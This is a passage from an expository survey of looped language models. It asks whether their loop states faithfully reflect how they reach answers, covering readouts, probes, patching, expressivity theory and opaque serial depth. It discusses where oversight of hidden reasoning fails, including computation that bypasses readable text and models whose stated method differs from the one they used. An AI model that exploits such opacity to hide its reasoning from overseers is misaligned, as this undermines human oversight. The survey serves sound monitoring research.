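# Do the intermediate steps of looped language models reflect how they reach their answers?

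## Looped models and what it means for their steps to be faithful

A looped language model, or recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An ordinary transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. It then converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector at any point on that path is called the hidden state. A looped model stores a smaller stack and repeats it, so the hidden state gets more processing without more weights in memory.

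Looped models are attractive mainly because they need fewer parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that their Ouro looped models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion respectively on most benchmarks. But their reasoning is harder to check. Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people read it to see how the model got there. A looped model can do much of that work in vectors, which people can't read directly. Researchers have tried to decode these vectors, and some of the decoded values look just like the steps of a calculation. This resemblance doesn't establish that the answer came from those steps, and even defining what that would mean takes some care.

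### The loop

One line describes the whole family:

h(t+1) = B(h(t), e)

Here h(t) is the hidden state after t loops, B is the shared block of layers, and e is the embedded input, the question in vector form. The weights in B stay the same from loop to loop, and only the state changes. After the last loop, an output head turns the state into next-token probabilities. The model then adds a token to the text and starts looping again for the next position. B contains attention, which moves information between positions, so each token's state can draw on the states of the tokens before it.

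Ouro takes in the question only once, at h(0) = e, so the recurrence simplifies to h(t+1) = B(h(t)). The block B is the entire stack of layers, 24 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, and the standard run has four loops. After each loop, an output head predicts the next token and an exit gate gives a probability of stopping there. In training, Zhu and colleagues score the prediction from every loop and weight the scores by the exit probabilities, with an extra term that keeps the gate from always choosing the last loop. So each loop learns to predict the next token. If the training text reads "3 × 4 + 5 = 17", the target after the equals sign is 17 in all four loops, never the intermediate product 12.

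*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, introduced Huginn, the other much-studied design. Two layers, the prelude, turn the question into e. Four layers form the loop, and two more, the coda, turn the final state into a prediction. The state starts as random noise, and in every loop an adapter matrix merges e with the current state before the four layers run. With 32 loops, the eight stored layers unroll into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. In training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random for each sequence and scored only the prediction after the last loop. The random start and repeated input are meant to push the model towards an end state that does not depend on the starting state.

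*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls Ouro's design a carry loop and Huginn's a re-read loop. For *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained matched models of 730 million parameters with and without re-reading to isolate its effect. In a Huginn-like loop, repeating the input raised scores by 6.6 points on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and by 5.5 points on the coding test HumanEval+, but lowered them by 3.6 points on the mathematics problems of MATH500. They attribute the gains to later loops having a direct path back to the prompt, so the state need not carry all of it.

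That path also complicates any test of the steps. A later loop in Huginn can start over from e, so damaging an intermediate value may not hurt the answer. In Ouro, later loops get information only through the hidden states.

Nothing in the recurrence assigns one reasoning step to one loop. As the loops go on, the state often approaches a fixed point, a state that the block maps to itself. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that in Huginn different tokens settle after different numbers of loops, with hardly any relation to their place in the text (a rank correlation of 0.14). *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares untrained 12-layer models and finds that feeding the input back into the loop allows stable fixed points under most ways of normalising the state, though not under Ouro's. Without the input, every variant is unstable.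 Thirty-two loops therefore do not amount to 32 reasoning steps, and some of them may barely change the state.

### Three things called intermediate steps

Papers use "intermediate step" to mean at least three things. One is the loop state, the hidden state at a given token position at the end of a loop. Ouro's standard run produces four loop states for every token.

Another is the latent token, a position in the sequence that holds a continuous vector instead of a written reasoning token. The best-known example is Coconut, from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After the question, Coconut feeds the last hidden state at one position in as the input embedding at the next, without turning it into a word. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", it switches back to text. Training begins with written reasoning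 and replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, starting with the first steps.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same feedback with six continuous thoughts, but trains the model by self-distillation. The model learns two tasks together, answering after written reasoning and answering after continuous thoughts. An added loss pulls the hidden state just before the answer in the second task towards its counterpart in the first. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, CODI built on the small model GPT-2 reached 43.7%, compared with 44.1% for the same model trained to write out its reasoning and 34.1% for Coconut.

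Coconut and CODI loop along the sequence, from the top of the network at one position to the bottom at the next, which an ordinary transformer with no shared layers can do. Ouro and Huginn instead loop in depth, repeating layers at the same position. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls repeated depth "vertical" and a string of reasoning tokens "horizontal", and *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) divides the field along similar axes. These labels are unreliable, though, because *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists methods with explicit hidden-state feedback as vertical.

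A result about deleting latent tokens does not carry over to loop states without further argument. A latent token stays in the sequence, so the fourth continuous thought can attend directly to the first. At a single position in Ouro, by contrast, the state after loop 1 can affect loop 3 only through the state after loop 2.

The remaining kind of step is written reasoning, the text of the chain of thought. A model can have it alongside the other kinds. The "Thinking" versions of Ouro write out their reasoning, and they compute a full set of loop states for every token they write. If such a model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers 17, we can ask whether the answer depends on the written 12 and, separately, whether the four loop states for that 12 show how the model multiplied.

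A written token also holds much less information than a hidden state. Zhu, Peng and colleagues estimate about 15 bits for a token and about 41,000 for a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers, so decoding a loop state into one word discards nearly all of it. Nor does any training target guarantee that a particular vector represents a particular step. Hao and colleagues note that their objective trains a continuous thought to help predict what comes after, not to compress the written step it replaced. CODI's added loss applies at one token near the end.

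### Correct, plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of an explanation that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but doesn't reflect how the model reached the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

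A step can also be correct, meaning it matches a known right step for the problem. Step accuracy is the share of steps that are correct. It is easy to compute, but Jacovi and Goldberg rule it out as a measure of faithfulness, because labels of the right steps record what people think the model ought to do, and a good explanation of a wrong answer has to show the wrong reasoning. They also rule out human ratings, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers still often confuse correctness with faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 217 of them relied on the written reasoning being a true account of the computation for part of their method or safety case.

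Zhu and colleagues propose a definition for Ouro with two conditions. The thinking process must be procedurally correct, and it must be causally coupled to the final answer. They add a counterfactual test for the coupling: change the intermediate state, and the prediction should change accordingly. (They did not run that test, on the grounds that they could not manipulate the latent process, and looked instead at how predictions shift between loops.)

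The causal condition is the valuable one. Requiring correctness as well fits poorly with it, because a faithful description of a model's process may show the model reasoning wrongly and acting on that reasoning. Barez and colleagues list four requirements for faithful written reasoning: each step makes a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion rests on the steps, the steps disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. They relax the last because the model itself may reason badly. It is cleaner to call a step faithful when the answer depends on it in the way the step suggests, and to judge its correctness separately.

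The calculation 3 × 4 + 5 shows how the verdicts can differ. Suppose three models answer it directly, and an experimenter decodes each model's state after the second loop. The decoded value is 12 for models A and B, which both answer 17. Model C multiplies incorrectly, so its decoded value is 13 and it answers 18. Suppose the experimenter can then overwrite only the decoded value with 20 and let the remaining loops run.

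| Model | Decoded value | Answer | Answer after overwriting the value with 20 | Step correct? | Step faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 17 | 25 | yes | yes |
| B | 12 | 17 | 17 | yes | no |
| C | 13 | 18 | 25 | no | yes |

Model A adds 5 to whatever value its state holds for the product. Model B has the correct product, 12, in its state but reaches 17 without using it, perhaps by recalling a memorised sum. Without an intervention, A and B can't be distinguished by their decoded values or answers. B gets full marks for step accuracy and C gets none. Only A meets the two-part definition of Zhu and colleagues, which groups C's failure with B's even though C's decoded 13 explains its answer exactly.

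Model B is plausible. Barez and colleagues recount an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model relied partly on features that act like a lookup table for rough sums ("something near 36" plus "something near 60"), but when it was asked for its method, its answer described ordinary column addition with carrying.

Real models will rarely be pure cases. A model might use its 12 on most sums and bypass it on familiar ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, someone will always find an input where it fails. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree, for each task and type of input, rather than as a yes or no.

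### Reading a state and changing it

A readout, one of two tools for reading intermediate states, passes a state through the model's own output layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. It is usually called the logit lens. Olszowiec and colleagues argue that it suits looped models better than ordinary ones, because every loop ends at the same place in the network as the last loop, where the output head normally takes over. In Huginn, the state can go straight to the output matrix or through the coda first (the "coda lens"), and the two methods can give different results. From the same state at the end of Huginn's block, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, got words like "unity" and "friendships" with the logit lens and digits with the coda lens.

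A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some value, such as the product 12, from the hidden state. It can find information that the output layer does not express. But a successful probe shows only that the state contains enough information to work out the value, so a probe would succeed on both Model A and Model B.

Zhu and colleagues make the stronger claim that, because Ouro's training scores each loop's state directly, projecting that state into words gives a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents. Direct training is a good reason to trust the readout as a prediction, but it does not show that the next loop uses the decoded word. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that claims that a model is interpretable by design need the same testing as any other.

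The other two tools change states. Ablation means removing a state, or overwriting it with zeros, an average or noise, and checking whether the answer changes. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets one latent token at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI and counts the share of answers that change. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and a vector of zeros may be unlike any state the model produced in training. The answer may then change because the state is unfamiliar, rather than because a step was lost.

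Activation patching replaces the state with one from another run of the same model and checks whether the output changes as predicted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers can locate where the model handles the landmark by copying a state from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checking whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Everything the two prompts share stays fixed.

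For the sum, a good donor would be 4 × 5 + 1, whose product is 20 and whose answer is 21. Suppose we patch the state that seems to hold the product into the run on 3 × 4 + 5. If the answer becomes 25, the model has used the product from the donor and the 5 from the original question, as we would expect if the "12" were faithful. If it becomes 21, the patch has carried over a finished answer. If it stays at 17, the model either didn't use the patched state or recovered from the change. The patch has to be narrow, because copying a whole loop state copies everything else in the vector along with the decoded product, including whatever Model B really uses, and B could then look like A.

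### Necessity and sufficiency

Interventions can test whether a step is necessary or sufficient for the answer, and neither result implies the other. A step is necessary if removing it stops the model from reaching the answer. Researchers test this by patching a corrupted state into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call "noising". A step is sufficient if inserting it into a run that would otherwise go wrong produces the answer. The test for this is "denoising", which patches a clean state into a corrupted run.

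Papers use the word "sufficient" in different senses. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call written reasoning C sufficient when it leaves little uncertainty about the answer A, that is, when the entropy H(A | C) is low. Because this depends only on the text, "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17" meets the standard even if the model had already computed 17 before writing any of it. They add completeness, meaning that the prompt P provides almost no further information about the answer once C is known, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, and necessity, which they stress no one can establish from transcripts alone. Li and colleagues use sufficiency to mean how many latent tokens a model needs before the right answer can be decoded. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating both sufficiency and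 necessity as probabilities. It defines a step's necessity as the probability that replacing it with a different step would have made a correct answer wrong.

The sum shows why the two directions differ. Model A needs both a product and the number to add, so the 12 is necessary, and removing it makes the model lose its answer. But the 12 is not sufficient for 17. When an experimenter inserts it into a run on 8 × 9 + 2, Model A answers 14, because it still adds the 2. An experimenter who tried only insertion and looked only for 17 would miss a step that the model uses.

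Redundancy can cause the opposite error, making a step that the model used look idle. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, removing one doesn't change it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe components in ordinary transformers that are idle until a researcher disables another component, and then perform its function. In one measurement they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. A re-read loop has a possible backup built into its design. If a researcher deletes the 12 from Huginn's state after the second loop, the third loop still receives 3, 4 and 5 through e and may multiply again. The answer would then stay the same, and the 12 would look idle even if the undisturbed run had depended on it. Replacing the 12 with a 20 at a late loop, when few loops remain to redo the multiplication, is a fairer test than erasing it early.

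## What theory says loops can compute

To erase or replace a step, an experimenter needs some idea of which steps the model might take. Theorists have worked out several possibilities, starting with what ordinary transformers can do. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of sequential work before each token. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places essentially all known results for transformers without written reasoning inside TC0. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve for inputs of any length, using gates that count how many of their inputs are on.

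If a widely believed conjecture holds, tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long list of shuffles is outside the complexity class TC0. A model that writes down the order after each shuffle can do it, because each token it writes gives it another run through its layers. Looping also adds runs through the layers, but doesn't require the model to write tokens.

### Simulating written reasoning

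Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that loops can replace written reasoning steps. For any ordinary transformer with L layers that writes m reasoning tokens, there is a looped transformer that gives the same output after m loops, with only a constant number of extra layers in its block.

The construction adds m blank tokens to the question and fills in one per loop. In loop t, the block computes the token the original model would have written at step t, converts it to an embedding, and places it in the next position as input for the next loop. A counter in the hidden state marks the current position. Positions before it stay fixed, and those after it hold scratch values that later loops overwrite. A readout of the filled positions would accurately show how this model reaches its answer, because each one holds exactly the token the original model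 would have written and the next loop depends on it.

The assumptions are fairly demanding. The original model must always pick its most probable token instead of sampling, and all arithmetic has fixed precision. The hidden state needs extra coordinates to store positions and the counter, and their number grows roughly in proportion to log(n + m) for a question of n tokens. Choosing the most probable token inside the block takes a network as wide as the square of the vocabulary size, or 2.5 billion units for 50,000 tokens. The theorem also relies on blank tokens, which Ouro and Huginn don't add, so it doesn't describe repeated loops at a single position. Its layout is closer to Coconut's, where each latent step has its own position.

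Saunshi and colleagues set the weights by hand, so their proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a plain looped transformer on 10,000 single facts and 10,000 two-hop questions, expecting the first loop to retrieve the linking entity and the second to use it. Accuracy on test questions stayed far from perfect, especially out of distribution. Ouro's smaller model also falls short of what one hop per loop would allow. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports that the model answers 82% of two-hop questions about fictional facts after four loops, but never more than 56% of three-hop ones.

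A looped model can also reach the same answer another way. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a one-layer block can combine n shuffles in log2(n) loops, rounded up, by merging neighbours in pairs. With eight shuffles, the final position holds the combined effect of the last two after one loop, the last four after two loops and all eight after three. Someone following the cups by eye would instead note their order after each shuffle. The model gets the right answer even though its final position never holds any of those intermediate orders.

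### Reachability in about log2(D) loops

Zhu and colleagues prove a related result to suggest why looping might help a model combine facts. Their problem is a directed graph with n vertices. Some of its edges are stored in the weights, like learned facts, and others appear in the prompt. The question is whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. Let D be the longest shortest path between any two connected vertices. A one-layer looped transformer with a single attention head can answer every such question after

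1 + ⌈log2 max(1, D)⌉ loops,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For D = 8 that is four loops.

The construction has one token per vertex, each with a vector of 2n numbers. The first n identify the vertex, and the other n are ones and zeros marking which vertices it is known to reach. If R is the full table of marks and A the table of edges stored in the weights, each loop computes

R(t+1) = R(t) ∨ R(t)² ∨ A

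Here ∨ means "or", and R² marks every pair of vertices connected by two known paths joined end to end. Attention computes R², as each vertex looks up the lists of all the vertices on its own list and adds their entries to its own. The path length that R is sure to cover therefore doubles with every loop. The formula includes an extra loop because the stored edges enter only at the end of the first loop.

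Attention gives every token a nonzero weight, so vertices that aren't on the list also contribute a little signal. Zhu and colleagues choose the weights so that these contributions total at most 1/(4n), while each vertex on the list contributes at least 1/n. A hard threshold at 1/(2n) then separates the two. Ouro uses standard normalisation and has no such threshold.

They acknowledge this and other gaps. Their proof needs full attention, in which every token attends to every other, whereas tokens in Ouro attend only to what came before. The proof also assumes that the graph is given as a table, and the loop count excludes the work of building that table from a list of edges. The construction needs wide vectors, with 2,000 numbers for a graph of 1,000 entities. Each loop takes on the order of n³ operations, so even a few loops can require a lot of computation. They conclude that the theorem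 suggests one mechanism but does not by itself explain Ouro's advantage in practice.

### Eight hops in three loops

A leaner version of the same trick, pointer jumping, shows what doubling does to intermediate steps. Suppose the prompt gives a chain A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H → I → J and so on, and asks where eight hops from A lead. Write p(t, v) for the vertex that v points to after t loops, so that p(0, v) is simply the next one in the chain. In each loop, every vertex replaces its pointer with the pointer of the vertex it points to:

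p(t+1, v) = p(t, p(t, v))

| After | A points to | Hops from A | Source of the pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | B | 1 | given |
| loop 1 | C | 2 | B's pointer |
| loop 2 | E | 4 | C's pointer |
| loop 3 | I | 8 | E's pointer |

The model reaches the answer, I, after three loops. Starting from A, it has formed only hops 2, 4 and 8. A person would write out all eight hops, from B to I. Only three of those hops would appear in A's loop states, so the process would look incomplete when compared with the person's list. If the comparison also required hop 1 after loop 1, hop 2 after loop 2 and hop 3 after loop 3, none of the states would match.

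Yet the process is correct, and the answer depends on every pointer in the table. If an experimenter overwrites A's E with F just before the third loop, the answer changes from I to J. The steps missing from A's position are computed at other positions. For example, D never appears at A's position, but C got its pointer to E from D, so changing the edge D → E in the prompt could change the answer.

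On the same chain, the construction by Zhu and colleagues also needs only three loops to establish that A leads to I, because every edge here is in the prompt. But it keeps the shorter paths. After two loops, A's list contains B, C, D and E, so a probe would find each of the first four human steps. From then on only E matters, because only E's own list includes I. The model would still reach I if D were deleted from A's list at that point. This construction therefore holds more of the correct steps than the previous one, but after two loops its answer no longer depends on B, C or D.

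### Opaque serial depth

The theorems so far each concern one kind of task or one construction. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that applies to any architecture, which is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can run without passing through something a person can read.

The definition of opaque serial depth treats the model as a circuit. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the limit on size, every network would count as shallow, because a huge lookup table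 could compute the same function. Someone must also choose which points in the computation count as readable, normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound from the network as built. They add up the operations along its longest path. A sum of n numbers counts as log2(n) steps, rounded up, because the additions can run in pairs. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

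- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, sums four numbers and applies the activation, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and sums four numbers, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The same calculation gives 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the smallest they analysed, and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, both at maximum context length.

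In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. For L layers of width d and a text of T tokens, the opaque depth, which is the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through the text, grows as L(log T + log d). A longer text barely increases it. A calculation that needs a longer chain has to pass partly through the text, which supports an argument for reading written reasoning. The argument doesn't cover calculations short enough to finish before the model writes its next token, and it doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the text.

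Each loop passes the block's output back to its input as a vector, so k loops multiply the block's depth by k, and reasoning that once needed written steps may fit between two tokens. Counting all of this depth as opaque assumes that the loop states are unreadable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same assumption about Coconut's continuous thoughts, though they note that the logit lens might make those readable. If a readout fully captured what a loop state contributes to the answer, every loop would end at a readable point and looping would add no opaque depth. How worrying the added depth is therefore depends on whether the readouts are faithful.

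Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, settle the choice by rule. Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they count a point as readable only if it outputs tokens that got their meaning from pre-training on human-understandable material. Developers must not add other kinds of output there, train the tokens to encode a different kind of data, or send training gradients back through them. Loop states fail, being continuous vectors that gradients pass through. For a standard transformer with context length S, the resulting depth is roughly

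L × (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17)

For a block of 24 layers, as in the smaller Ouro, with vectors of 2,048 numbers and a context of 4,096 tokens, one loop has a depth of about 24 × (44 + 12 + 17) = 1,752, and four loops have a depth of about 7,000. Sheffield and colleagues put the deepest open-weight models with written reasoning at just under 17,000, so a looped model is unusually deep by this measure only when it runs many loops or has a large block.

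Developers can calculate this figure before training a model, but it doesn't account for how training changes the text. It still counts reasoning as readable if training has garbled it, so only measuring written reasoning at different loop counts can show whether deeper models write less informative text.

### Sharing the cache between loops

Multiplying by k assumes that loops at different positions stay in step. When a transformer generates text, it stores vectors called keys and values for each earlier token so that attention can reuse them. A looped model normally keeps a separate cache of these vectors for each loop, so the first loop on a new token can use only the vectors that the first loop produced for earlier tokens.

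Sharing one cache across all four loops takes a quarter of the memory of keeping four. But if every loop reads a cache that the fourth loop wrote, the first loop on a new token can start from results that took four loops to compute. Three loops later, the model caches its own, deeper results for the next token. Each token adds about three passes through the block to the longest opaque path. In the 24-layer example, 1,000 generated tokens would raise the bound from 7,000 to more than five million. The model still writes every token, but the path no longer has to go through the text. Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that depth would grow linearly with the number of tokens in a cache-sharing variant that Geiping and colleagues proposed alongside Huginn.

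Ouro loses little accuracy when its loops share a cache during generation. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the last loop's cache lowered accuracy from 78.92% to 78.85% on GSM8K and from 82.40% to 80.40% on MATH-500. Sharing the cache while the model read the prompt lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than 10 points, so in practice the long path would run through generated tokens only. These scores show that the path can exist in a working model, but not that Ouro uses it to reason.

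The difference between depth for a single token and depth over a whole answer matters for claims about commercial models. Sheffield and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI's Astra may be looped. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the model's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he meant the depth for a single token, the depth over a whole answer could be much greater.

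### What theory leaves to experiment

Depth bounds limit how much a model could do silently, and the constructions are examples of what it might do within those limits, but neither establishes which procedure a model learns in training. Trained models do sometimes cover several steps in one loop. Saunshi and colleagues trained a one-layer model with six loops to follow 32 links through a sequence of letters. Following one link per loop would have covered only six links, but the model was right 99.5% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

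Trained models don't have to follow a doubling schedule either. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a two-layer block on eight-hop walks, scoring only the final answer. With six loops, the model's readouts moved along the path quickly in some loops and slowly in others before settling on the answer. Both an eight-step answer key and the 2, 4, 8 sequence of pointer jumping would fit this model badly.

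Models with the same architecture, task and training method can still give different readouts. *Inside the Loop* (2026) compares runs of a two-layer model with 16 loops on a four-hop task, differing only in their random seed. In one run, the logit lens shows hop 2, hop 3 and the answer in turn, with peak probabilities of 0.53, 0.93 and 1.00. In another, it never shows hop 2 or hop 3 alone. After 13 loops it still gives those two hops and the answer a probability of 0.28 each, and it settles on the answer only after the last loop. Yet new probes, tested on separate prompts, recovered every hop in order from all three runs that solved the task. Finding out whether the second model uses those hops would require interventions, like those *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports on models trained on multi-hop chains.

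## How the predicted answer changes from loop to loop

Theory doesn't establish which procedure a trained looped model follows, so researchers have studied the models directly. The simplest approach is to read out an answer after every loop and see when it changes. Ouro suits this because its training loss includes the prediction from each loop. Zhu and colleagues treated changes in the answer as evidence of faithfulness. They argued that if the answer keeps changing, the loops can't merely be justifying a decision the model had already made.

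### The Quora experiment

A known weakness of written reasoning is that ordinary models often appear to choose an answer before they write a chain of thought, which then rationalises the choice. In that case, an observer could predict the answer before the reasoning starts, and the answer would stay the same even on ambiguous questions, where more thought might otherwise change it.

For ambiguous questions, Zhu and colleagues used Quora Question Pairs, a dataset from the question-and-answer site Quora. The task is to decide whether two short questions have the same intent. One pair is "How do we prepare for Union Public Service Commission?" and "How do I prepare for civil service?" The dataset labels the pair as having the same intent, though a reasonable person could disagree.

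For comparison, they used Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. A linear probe predicted its eventual answer with a ROC AUC of 0.99. ROC AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. They concluded that the model's reasoning hardly affects its answers. However, an answer that a probe can predict early may still depend on the text that follows.

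They then trained probes on the smaller Ouro. Each probe used the state at one layer to predict the answer the model would give at the end of loop 2, 3 or 4. Probes inside a loop predicted that loop's answer well, but probes on the state at the end of the previous loop did not predict it reliably. The probes' ROC AUC rose quickly within each loop and fell part of the way back at the start of the next.

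Finally, they compared the answers from different loops on 1,000 pairs. The answers from loops 2 and 3 matched on 551 pairs, and those from loops 2 and 4 matched on 361. From loop 4 onwards, each loop's answers matched the next loop's on nearly all 1,000. They offer two explanations for the agreement between later loops: the model never learned to reason beyond the four loops used in training, and the answer gradually converges to a fixed point.

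Zhu and colleagues conclude that the disagreement up to loop 4 is "precisely what a faithful latent process should exhibit". They call the measure an "observational proxy" for the counterfactual test they did not run.

### What agreement counts can show

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave the larger Ouro model a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its top prediction was "Paris" at the end of every loop. The model may have worked out this easy answer in the first loop and kept it, so a stable answer isn't necessarily a rationalisation.

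Changing answers are just as hard to interpret. Suppose two people label question pairs "yes" or "no" without reading them. One says yes to a share a of the pairs, the other to a share b, both at random. They agree when both say yes or both say no, so their expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two labellers answer independently, one saying yes 90% of the time and the other 30%, both say yes on 27% of pairs and both say no on 7%. They agree on 34%, slightly less than Ouro's loops 2 and 4. Suppose three such labellers, with yes-rates of 90%, 56% and 33%, stand in for loops 2, 3 and 4. The first and second would agree on 55% of pairs and the first and third on 36%, close to the published counts. These rates are invented, and Ouro's may be quite different. But Zhu and colleagues give neither the share of "yes" answers at each loop nor each loop's accuracy alongside the counts, so the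 counts don't rule out this explanation.

Agreement of 36% on a yes-or-no question is strange, since two fair coins would agree half the time. The formula can also be written as ½ + 2(a − ½)(b − ½), so unrelated labellers agree less than half the time only when one mostly answers yes and the other mostly answers no. If the loops are related, loop 4 reversed 64% of the answers from loop 2.

That many reversals would make it unlikely that loop 2 held a sensible provisional view. Suppose loop 4 is right on 80% of the pairs. Loop 2 can be right only where it agrees with a correct loop 4 or disagrees with an incorrect one. The two loops agree on 36.1% of pairs and loop 4 is wrong on 20%, so loop 2 is right on at most 56.1%, barely better than guessing. This maximum falls as the final answers become more accurate. We would therefore expect low agreement if the early readout did not yet mean much.

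The answer read out from an early loop can be poor for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped models on modular arithmetic and varied how much each loop's prediction counted in training. The weighting changed the sequence of states itself, and with it the quality of the intermediate answers. A loop's prediction therefore depends partly on how much weight it was given in training.

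The probe result is better evidence than the counts. It suggests that each loop computes something that a linear probe can't find in the previous state. But the result would be the same if a loop computed a new answer from the two questions without using the provisional one. To tell whether a loop revises the provisional answer or starts again, an experimenter has to change the earlier state, as later studies of looped models do.

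### Changed answers on other tasks

Readouts from other tasks show both meaningful revisions and unproductive changes. Wang and Reid tracked concepts inside each loop with a Jacobian lens. This tool estimates how small changes to a state in the middle of the network affect a later state, averaged over 1,000 passages of text, and uses that estimate to translate the earlier state into words. On a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens found only words like "boots" and "footwear" in loop 1 of the larger Ouro. "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, appeared in loop 2 and stayed.

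Ouro correctly answered "lira" to a related question about which currency that country used before 2002. Wang and Reid counted the combinations of layer and token position where the lens found a given concept. The count for "euro", the tempting wrong answer, peaked at 259 in loop 2 and then fell to 188, while the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops. This looks much more like revision than the Quora counts do, because the count that rises is for a concept needed to reach the right answer.

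Huginn is a clear case in which changing answers do not indicate reasoning. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) gave it 128 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. They read its choice from the probabilities of the option labels and compared the choice after each loop with the one after loop 32. The table shows the changes between loop 4 and loop 32.

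| Test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong | Unchanged | Right after loop 4 | Right after loop 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 | 27 | 44 |
| ARC-Challenge | 23 | 27 | 51 | 27 | 31 | 27 |

On MMLU, more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the most common change was from one wrong answer to another. On ARC-Challenge, 101 of the 128 answers changed, and Huginn finished with 21% right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. By the reasoning of the Quora experiment, the ARC-Challenge run would count as more faithful than the MMLU run.

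Predictions from different loops agree far more often on ordinary text, where most tokens are easier to predict than an ambiguous yes or no. Wang and Reid found that the larger Ouro's top prediction after loop 3 matched its final one for 92% of tokens in Wikipedia articles. The 36% agreement on Quora pairs therefore doesn't show how often Ouro changes its predictions in general.

Olszowiec and colleagues tested eight models from four families to find the loop at which each token is decided, which they define as the first loop after which its top prediction never changes. Five of the models are carry loops: the two sizes of Ouro, their Thinking versions, and LoopUS, a Qwen model converted into a looped one. The other three, Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, are re-read loops. After each model generated answers to mathematics problems and other prompts, the researchers collected every loop's prediction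 for every token.

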